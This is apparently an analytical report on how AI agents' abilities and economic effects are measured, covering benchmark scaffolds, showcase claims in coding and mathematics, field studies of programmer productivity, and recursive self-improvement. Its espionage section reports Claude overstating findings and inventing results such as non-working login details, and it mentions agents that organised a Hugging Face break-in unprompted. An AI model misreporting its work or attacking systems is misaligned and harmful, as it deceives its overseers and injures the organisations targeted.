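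The increase reflects changes in scaffolding as well as in the models. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, which helps run the index, reports pairing the three newest models with stronger scaffolding. Running the older models in the new scaffold would show how much of the improvement came from each.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, think that even a score of 100 per cent would not mean that agents could replace freelancers. The projects come with well-defined instructions and need little outside input, while a working designer has to find out what the client wants, negotiate changes and sometimes talk the client out of a bad idea. A low score can also understate an agent's value, because the automation rate gives no credit for a project that a professional could finish in an hour after the agent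 had done most of it. Sharing work in this way might change freelancing a good deal before agents can complete many projects on their own.

### One model with two scaffolds

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard scaffold that the foundation uses for every company's models. On the same day, without any retraining, it scored 99.9 per cent with a scaffold that used OpenAI's own features for managing the context window.

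The extra points gained with the scaffold depend partly on the model's own ability, so its contribution isn't limited to the 62.7 per cent. A scaffold that manages context selects which parts of a long history the model sees, but the model still has to work out the game from them. A weaker model given the same help might gain very little.

The standard scaffold gives every company's model the same conditions, but those conditions may suit some models better than others. Developers train models to work with particular tools and formats, as Anthropic did with Claude. If OpenAI trained Astra to rely on OpenAI's own method of managing context, part of that training would be useless in a scaffold without that method.

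The 62.7 per cent figure is better for comparing models under the same conditions, while a customer who can use OpenAI's software cares more about the 99.9 per cent. Neither figure is enough to show that the model can handle unfamiliar problems in general. Researchers would have to check that the scaffold contained nothing designed for these games, then test the same model and scaffold on games that the developers had never seen. They could also run several models in several scaffolds. If every model gained about as much from OpenAI's scaffold, the improvement would come mostly from software that anyone could copy. If only Astra gained, the improvement would come from how the model and scaffold work together, and no single score could be assigned to the model alone.

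## Showcase claims and what checking them found

A benchmark gives every model the same tasks and records both failures and successes. Headline achievements, such as a new compiler or a proof of an old conjecture, usually come from companies that chose the task and decided what to publish. In a 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not." Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that he also complained that companies often don't disclose what a result cost, how much mathematicians guided the model, or how much of the solution was already in the literature.

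Four questions cover most of what needs checking in these claims, in mathematics and in other fields: who set the goal, what people did during the run, how many other attempts failed, and who verified the result.

### A compiler and a translated program

In February 2026, Anthropic announced that a team of agents had written a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions for a processor. Carlini writes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that he ran 16 agents on Claude Opus 4.6 for two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000. They produced 100,000 lines of code.

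Carlini set the goal of compiling the Linux kernel and specified parts of the design. No central agent assigned the work. Each agent picked a task and claimed it by writing a small file to a shared folder, a procedure Carlini had built into the scaffold.

Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) describes the supervision as minimal. That is fair for the coding, but Carlini supervised the agents through the tests he wrote, which took most of his effort. When the agents kept breaking old features while adding new ones, he introduced stricter automatic checks. When they started compiling the Linux kernel, all 16 ran into the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established free compiler, and a random selection with the new one. If the kernel failed, the agent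 could narrow down which of the selected files was responsible, and different agents could work on different files.

The agents therefore had a finished compiler to compare theirs with, although they had no internet access. The model had probably also seen the source code of several compilers in training.

Carlini had given the same project to earlier models. Opus 4.5 produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. The new compiler passes 99 per cent of most test suites and builds Linux for three families of processor. Carlini is open about its failures. On ordinary PC processors, it has to call GCC for one stage of starting Linux, because its own code for that stage takes up more than 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. The code it produces is less efficient than GCC's, even with all its own optimisations on and all of GCC's off. Carlini tried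 hard to remove several of these limitations and mostly failed.

Anthropic published the code, so anyone can test these claims. According to Willison (2026), Chris Lattner, creator of the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Lattner thought that AI was automating implementation, which made design more important, and that rewriting programs in other languages was becoming a job for AI.

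Three months later, Jarred Sumner did a job of that kind on Bun, a program he created to run JavaScript. He used agents to translate its 535,496 lines from the language Zig into Rust in 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and that he did much of the work with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how Sumner divided the work among four groups of 16 agents after an earlier arrangement proved too slow, and banned slow commands. The agents translated the code in about two days, with two critical reviews of each set of changes. None of it compiled at first, and Claude spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors.

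*Opinion on Bun's RIIR* quotes Sumner as saying on 5 May that there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely." The Bun team adopted the code nine days later.

A port is easier to specify than a new program, because the old version defines what the new one should do. Bun also had a test suite that could reveal differences between the two versions. The agents didn't have to work out what users needed, which Brand and Burnham consider a large part of a freelancer's job.

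The port has a better claim to practical importance than the compiler because people use it. Sumner says that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on the Rust version since 17 June, and that "barely anyone noticed" except that it starts 10 per cent faster on Linux. Willison (2026) supports this account, having found in his copy of Claude Code a Bun version number higher than that of any full public release. The port was therefore good enough to ship, but it is still uncertain whether people will find the new code easy to maintain, which was one of the things Sumner had wanted to find out.

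### Open problems on a fixed budget

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left hundreds of unsolved problems, and AI companies have used them to show what their models can do. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of them (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing the problems, objected that GPT-5 had only found solutions already in the literature, which was useful but not what Weil had claimed.

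A claim from May 2026 held up much better. OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set of a given size can be exactly one unit apart. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. Bloom, who had criticised using Erdős problems to measure AI progress, counts this among the results that mark a "watershed moment" for AI in mathematics.

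OpenAI followed it in August with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Willison (2026) noted that the company put the cost of each result at less than $2,000 without saying how many problems it had tried and failed to solve. If it had spent $2,000 on each of 100 problems to get ten results, each success would have cost $20,000. Scientific American also weakened the claim that these problems had seen no progress for at least a decade, reporting that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas from other mathematicians without properly citing them.

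Bloom and Epoch AI then designed a test that would count the failures. Bloom chose 68 of the open problems on his website, picking those he thought most interesting and difficult. Each model got one attempt at each problem, without human help and with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had to submit a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

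GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI had at first assumed too low a price for Astra, so the agent could spend more than intended. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore did not count a third solution, which had cost $405.

They also made extra attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different scaffolds. Across all attempts it solved five problems.

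| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The set {1, 2, 4} qualifies, but {1, 2, 3} doesn't, because 1 + 2 = 3. Doubling from 1 always works and gives n numbers with a largest member of 2ⁿ⁻¹. Some sets have a slightly smaller largest member, such as {3, 5, 6, 7}, which reaches 7 instead of 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest member N is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, so that N ≥ c · 2ⁿ for some constant c > 0. Astra proved that no such constant exists.

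The cost per solution depends heavily on which attempts we count. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate about $10,000 per solution, based on $300 an attempt and a 3 per cent success rate. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved, although some of that money was spent solving the same problem again.

Failing to solve a problem within these limits also doesn't show that the model can't solve it. Astra made 172 further attempts on 56 of the unsolved problems, about three each, and all failed. But a model with a 20 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail three times in a row about half the time. Requiring a Lean proof also makes the task harder. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the unit-distance disproof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because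 Lean's library lacked a result that the disproof relied on.

By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They covered 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant.

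372 is about 9 per cent of 4,000, but that isn't a success rate. OpenAI may have left out correct solutions it considered minor, one group can contain several results, and some of the published proofs may be wrong. The figure is still more informative than the August announcement, because it gives some idea of how many problems the company tried.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI said that nearly every manuscript came from one prompt to one agent. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* mentions two exceptions to the usual procedure, one of them a result related to the Riemann hypothesis that a person had edited for readability. OpenAI didn't publish the prompts, so readers can't tell whether a prompt only stated the problem or also included a mathematician's suggestion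 of how to approach it. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said that people should treat claims about single prompts as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

Errors turned up within a day. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after someone found a sign error, and revised 14 others. Those are a small share of the original 722, but mathematicians had hardly started reading them. About 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs, and OpenAI acknowledged that the others might contain mistakes. Engadget described the release as confirmed by OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians, but International Business Times reports that the group has not endorsed the findings.

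One of the largest claims is an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, no efficient algorithm can find even slightly better approximate answers than current methods do. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result after hearing rumours of an AI proof. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof has a Lean certificate but that apparently nobody understands it yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her, told him the paper read like the work of someone on psychedelics.

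People still have to check that the formal statement in Lean matches the original problem. Suppose a model claims to have proved that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous open problem, but the statement in Lean has "odd numbers" in place of "primes". Lean would accept the proof, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number. People also have to judge whether the result is new or interesting, which Lean can't assess.

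The written paper can also differ from the proof a computer checked. On 8 September, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the motion of fluids, with a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the two don't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. If Hansen is right, the claim stands, but mathematicians can't learn why the Lean proof works by studying the paper.

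OpenAI had outside experts check a later result before publishing the proof. It announced on 26 October that a model had shown that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists checked whether the Lean statement matched the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They added that they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released.

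The evidence that agents can solve hard open problems is therefore strong, even though most of the 722 manuscripts still need checking. The overlap with Epoch AI's list is some evidence that the problems are important, because Bloom picked those on the list before OpenAI published its solutions. How much people contributed is harder to establish without the missing prompts, which only OpenAI can supply. It will also take time to learn what other mathematicians can do with proofs that hardly anyone has understood.

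### Research that people have to judge

Most research has no test suite to pass or formal statement to prove. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a major AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar result.

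Because the work was unpublished, the agents probably could not have copied the answers. The original authors knew the questions well, but they may have judged the agents against their own approach. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, since agents that produced acceptable research half the time would fail on both questions a quarter of the time. The study shows that agents can finish the programming in a research project without producing research that experts accept, so a company that counted completed experiments would overestimate the agents' contribution.

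Anthropic said on 23 September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. A group in Copenhagen then told the New York Times that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Both accounts can be true, because Claude could have helped by combining the group's findings with other evidence. But the group's account undermines any suggestion that Claude made the discovery on its own.

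Laboratory experiments can show whether the enzyme system is real, but not who deserves the credit. That would require comparing what the Copenhagen group had given Claude with what Claude produced. If the group had already identified the system and worked out what it did, Claude's contribution may have been small. It would be more impressive if Claude had noticed something in the data that the group had missed for four years. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the size of Claude's contribution remains in dispute.

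### An espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a report on hackers who had used Claude against about 30 organisations. The company attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-backed group and estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People chose the targets and, by Anthropic's estimate, stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each operation.

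According to the report, the hackers succeeded in only a small number of cases. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, such as login details that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its claims. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The percentage also depends on how one measures work. An agent that carries out 900 of an operation's 1,000 steps has done 90 per cent of them, but the other 100 may include choosing the victim and deciding what to steal.

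Several security researchers doubted the claim. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get these models to do things that nobody else could. Others compared Claude to the automated hacking tools that people have used for years, or complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let defenders check its account. Anthropic sells Claude for defending against attacks, so it benefits if customers believe that attackers are using AI effectively.

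The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 makes Anthropic's account easier to believe, because the agents that carried it out organised a break-in with nobody directing them. But those agents ran on much newer models and had the computing budget of a large AI company, so the attack can't confirm what Claude did in 2025. Anthropic has the records of Claude's side of the campaign, and the 80 to 90 per cent figure remains its own estimate.

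## Field studies of agents at work

Field studies follow people doing their normal jobs. A company's showcase projects are a poor guide to ordinary work because the company chose them. Most field studies look at programmers, because software projects keep a dated record of every change. The results depend heavily on what the researchers count. An agent can help a programmer write more code without the company releasing more software, and any extra software it does release may go unused.

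### METR's slowdown and the attempt to repeat it

METR ran the best-known field trial between February and June 2025, using tools that are now long out of date. It recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real tasks, 246 in total, and predicted how long each would take (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI on each task.

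Programmers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent.

The programmers defined the tasks before the coin flip, so they couldn't make AI look productive by splitting a job into smaller pieces. They reported their own hours, which is a weakness. But people who think a tool saves them time are more likely to understate their hours with it than exaggerate them, so this probably didn't cause the slowdown.

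The setting was hard for AI. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, and the programmers already knew the code well. Only 44 per cent of the programmers had used Cursor, the main AI tool in the trial, before it began. Becker and colleagues warn that the result doesn't show that AI is useless in other settings, or that later models won't help in this one.

METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. For the original ten, tasks now took 18 per cent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For the newcomers, tasks took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

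METR considers these estimates unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

Suppose, for example, that a programmer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours with or without AI, and the other two take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. The ten tasks take 20 hours in total with AI instead of 56, a saving of 64 per cent. If the programmer leaves the two long tasks out of the trial, it will show no saving.

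METR therefore thinks the true speedup was probably larger than it measured. It also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put some people off. Programmers running several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a re-analysis posted on a forum, puts the overall speedup at 6 per cent. With deliberately high allowances for the missing tasks and people, the estimate rises to about 20 per cent, though the author doesn't offer that as a best guess.

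The refusals are some evidence that the tools had improved. But they reflect programmers' beliefs about AI, and in the first trial programmers had been wrong about whether it helped them.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year. The company measured progress in merged pull requests. A pull request is a batch of changes that a programmer submits for others to check, and merging it adds the changes to the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

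That ratio overstates the effect of AI, because other things changed at the company too. He and his colleagues compared each developer's output with the same developer's earlier output, adjusting for anything that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use.

Even this figure depends on the method. The basic model puts the average effect of adopting AI at 42 per cent. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with colleagues who hadn't yet adopted, give 14 and 18 per cent, and neither result is significant at the 5 per cent level. He and colleagues think these methods underestimate AI's effect, because they count the company-wide surge of early 2026 as an effect of the date.

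Developers could have gamed the public target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, but the median size rose from 35 to 61 changed lines. They were also active about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. On this evidence, He and colleagues conclude that developers weren't simply gaming the metric, but the researchers can't tell how useful the extra code is.

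Spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI tool by then, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. If AI accounts for about 14 of the 44 pull requests, as the main estimate implies, each extra pull request cost roughly $60, not counting other tools or reviewers' time. If the changes were worth making, that is cheap compared with an engineer's salary.

Adoption raised output by 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, where the effect wasn't statistically significant. The difference may partly explain why METR's programmers, who worked on large and mature projects, gained so little.

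He and colleagues describe their estimates as an upper bound for the industry, because the company had enthusiastic management, many new repositories and no limit on spending on AI tools. The bound applies only to tools of that period, though. Nine months after developers adopted AI, their output had reached about twice its earlier level and was still rising, and newer models might raise it further.

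### Who reads the code

At this company, pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The company filled the gap mainly with AI reviewers, which covered about 19 per cent of pull requests at first and 84 per cent by the end. The share that no human reviewed rose from 11 to 32 per cent. Since the total had roughly tripled, the number of pull requests without human review grew about ninefold.

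The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share that a person approved without comment stayed at about half.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These checks would catch a change that failed within days, but not one that made the software harder to maintain a year later.

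Records from other companies are less reassuring. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data that Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering work, collected from 22,000 developers. Individual output rose, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster. More code would naturally produce more bugs per developer, but the rise in incidents per pull request suggests that the average change became riskier.

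*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) found a milder version of the review problem in open-source AI projects. Across 224 organisations, at least 17 per cent of recent pull requests involved AI, a minimum because much AI use leaves no trace. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces. The gap disappeared when each contributor was weighted equally, so a few prolific contributors probably caused it.

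### From writing code to releasing it

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub to compare people who had just adopted an AI tool with similar developers in the same week a year earlier. This avoided a control group full of people who were using AI privately. They distinguished autocomplete, which suggests code as someone types, from agents that work alongside the developer and agents that finish a task alone.

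| Measure | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The commonly quoted 180 per cent rise in coding activity refers to commits; releases rose by only 30 per cent. Developers may choose to adopt a tool just as a busy period begins, so Demirer and colleagues matched people on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and ran the same analysis on coding tools that didn't use AI. Counting releases could still understate the benefit, because each release may contain more than it used to.

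Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by treating AI output and human effort as inputs that can't easily replace each other. Their estimate of how easily one substitutes for the other is 0.25, on a scale where 0 means not at all. For a single stage of work with equally weighted inputs, that gives

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is what the AI produces, H is human effort and Y is the finished output. Suppose all three start at 1 and human effort doesn't change. Doubling X raises Y by 21 per cent, and multiplying X by ten raises it by 26 per cent. After that, extra code adds almost nothing, because people can't test it, review it and decide what to release any faster. The equal weights are only for illustration, and the full model has several such stages.

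More software doesn't necessarily mean more use. Demirer and colleagues examined the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and the software site SourceForge. New apps generally became more common from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, didn't rise on any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. Many of the extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have discovered them yet, and the data don't show which. People also have limited time for apps, so total use could stay flat even if the apps improved.

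App stores also leave out the software that companies write for themselves, where agents might be most useful. In a McKinsey survey, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build the same thing with coding agents. Building software in-house can save a company money without adding to app-store downloads.

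### What companies say about their earnings

McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40 per cent of respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22 per cent. Use of AI of any kind is less common among American businesses as a whole. The share of firms using it rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to US Census figures cited by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok in August 2026.

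Wider use has had little visible effect on earnings. In McKinsey's survey, 37 per cent of respondents said AI had contributed anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes. IT Brief Australia gives 39 per cent for the previous year's survey. This measure could miss growing benefits, since a company whose gain rose from 1 to 4 per cent of earnings would be counted the same way in both years. But the share reporting both a gain of at least 5 per cent and significant value from AI was also flat, at about 6 per cent, so a large hidden increase seems unlikely.

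By contrast, 80 per cent of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity. METR's first trial is a good reason to be careful with that number. In a later post about its own survey, METR (2026) calls surveys "flawed but useful" and says their worst problem is that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. An executive estimating AI's contribution to earnings has an even harder job than a programmer estimating time saved, because nobody knows what the company would have earned without it.

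Predictions about jobs have been unreliable too. In 2025, 32 per cent of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In 2026, only 14 per cent said it had, yet 39 per cent expected a reduction over the next year. McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI, so it benefits from the report's message that companies must reorganise to profit from AI.

### The claim that 95 per cent of projects fail

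*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from the MIT Media Lab's NANDA project, says that 95 per cent of organisations are getting "zero return". But the figures behind this claim concern how far organisations got with different kinds of tool. Sceptics often cite the report as evidence that 95 per cent of generative-AI projects fail.

| Stage reached | Specialised AI tools | General chatbots |
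|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 60% of organisations | 80% |
| Piloted | 20% | 50% |
| Successfully implemented | 5% | 40% |

The 95 per cent figure includes the 40 per cent of organisations that never investigated a specialised tool. Among organisations that piloted one, the failure rate was 75 per cent. Among those that piloted a general chatbot, 80 per cent went on to implement it.

"Success" meant that users or executives had reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. An organisation where nobody reported one may still have had some return. The sample was also small. If the 5 per cent refers to the 52 organisations whose representatives gave interviews, it means about three of them, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 16 per cent. Challapally and colleagues describe the figures as only "directionally accurate" and call their findings preliminary.

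The claim changed as it spread. Estrada (2025) wrote in Fortune that about 5 per cent of pilots achieve rapid revenue growth, which is a much stricter standard than a lasting effect on productivity. Three days later, Fortune (2025) wrote that investors had taken the report as an indictment of AI as a whole, which wasn't quite its conclusion. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) quotes a critic, Werbach, who called on the project to release its full data or retract the report.

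The 95 per cent figure therefore has the same weakness as McKinsey's finding that 80 per cent of respondents say AI makes them more productive. Both rely on what people said about effects that nobody measured. The 95 per cent figure is also older, because the research behind it ended in June 2025, before most companies had tried the current kind of agent. One finding in the report does help the optimists, which is that workers at more than 90 per cent of the companies surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for work, although only 40 per cent of companies had bought a subscription.

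### Whether the bottlenecks will last

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would expect large gains in coding to have small effects on earnings at first. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. After a method is invented, someone must build products with it, and people and organisations must change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous.

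The field studies support much of this. He and colleagues found that output barely changed when the company announced its target, and nearly doubled only after months of use and a new review system. McKinsey's flat earnings figures also fit, though they would fit equally well if AI wasn't very useful.

Critics reply that early bottlenecks are weak evidence about later agents. A human step limits output only as long as a human has to do it, and the company in He and colleagues' study handed much of its reviewing to AI within a year. Companies can also switch to a better model overnight, without putting up a new building. And people can start using AI before their employers adopt it, as the personal use in the MIT report shows. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made a similar point about unofficial use in its 2025 reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

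The disagreement is about whether agents can take over the slow steps as well as the fast ones. Replacing human reviewers removes a bottleneck only if the AI reviewers catch the mistakes that matter, and the Faros data suggest that some mistakes were getting through at many companies. Deciding what to build and persuading customers to use it may be even harder for agents, since they do worst on benchmarks that require judgement.

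Demirer and colleagues' figures are an early test of whether agents are taking over the later stages of software development. With autocomplete alone, commits rose by 36 per cent and releases by 10 per cent, a little over a quarter as much. With agents added, commits rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent, one sixth as much. Up to early 2026, better tools had raised output at every stage, but there was no sign that the later stages were catching up. Agents may save their work more often than people do, which would inflate the number of commits and exaggerate the gap. Repeating the study with newer agents would help to settle the question, because releases should rise nearly as fast as commits if agents are taking over the later stages.

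## Measurements of how far agents speed up AI research

Agents can help an AI company build a better agent, which then helps to build the next one. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and the largest claims about agents depend on it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade would exceed that of the industrial revolution. In its scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027.

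Unless agents speed up the research that improves them, transformative impact would have to come through ordinary firms, which adopt agents slowly and have so far seen little effect on their earnings. Such a feedback loop could let a few AI companies build far more capable systems before most firms had reorganised around the current ones. But the loop requires agents to speed up AI research as a whole, and most published figures measure something narrower.

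### Faster tasks and faster research

Claude writes more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code, according to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Neither figure measures research speed.

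If AI makes half the work ten times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55 of the original time, so it is only about 1.8 times faster. In general, if a share p of the work becomes k times faster, the overall speed-up is 1/(1 − p + p/k).

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share is ten times faster | Overall speed-up if that share takes no time |
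|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but they may also try ideas they would have skipped when each one took a week to program. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* quotes an Anthropic researcher who described finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks."

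METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to the eightfold increase in code, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Kwa says this is a personal opinion and that others at METR disagree. The calculation also assumes that a line of code is as valuable as it used to be, but Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

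Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a stricter definition, under which AI gives a company a fourfold "serial labor acceleration" if it is as useful as making every technical employee work four times as fast, in meetings as well as in coding. The post considered it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that level. Even a fourfold gain in labour wouldn't make AI progress four times faster, because researchers also need chips to run experiments, and working faster doesn't increase the supply of chips.

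### When the loop would sustain itself

A speed-up today doesn't guarantee further acceleration. Suppose a company needs 12 months to build a new generation of AI. That generation makes research g times faster, but the easiest improvements are now gone, so the next generation requires f times as much research. It will take 12 × f/g months, which is less than 12 only if g is greater than f.

| | 1st generation | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
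|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 2, f = 1.5 | 12 months | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| g = 1.5, f = 1.5 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| g = 1.5, f = 2 | 12 months | 16 | 21 | 28 |

Progress accelerates only if g is larger than f. With g = 2 and f = 1.5, the times add up to less than 48 months however many generations follow. This arithmetic is behind the phrase "intelligence explosion", although some physical limit would have to intervene before the number of generations became infinite. With g = 1.5 and f = 2, progress slows down even though every generation makes research 50 per cent faster.

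Bottlenecks can also stop the loop. If a tenth of the work can't go any faster, the total speed-up can't exceed tenfold, so g must fall towards 1 as the company approaches that limit. Training runs that take weeks, or decisions that people insist on making themselves, could be such bottlenecks.

Rodriguez describes a case where two years' worth of progress takes one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. In that case g is twice f. To know whether the real values are anything like this, researchers would need to measure how the speed-up changes over several generations, not just compare this year with last year.

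### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR made such a comparison, with far more access than outsiders usually get. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, records of spending on agents, and internal surveys. They also held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

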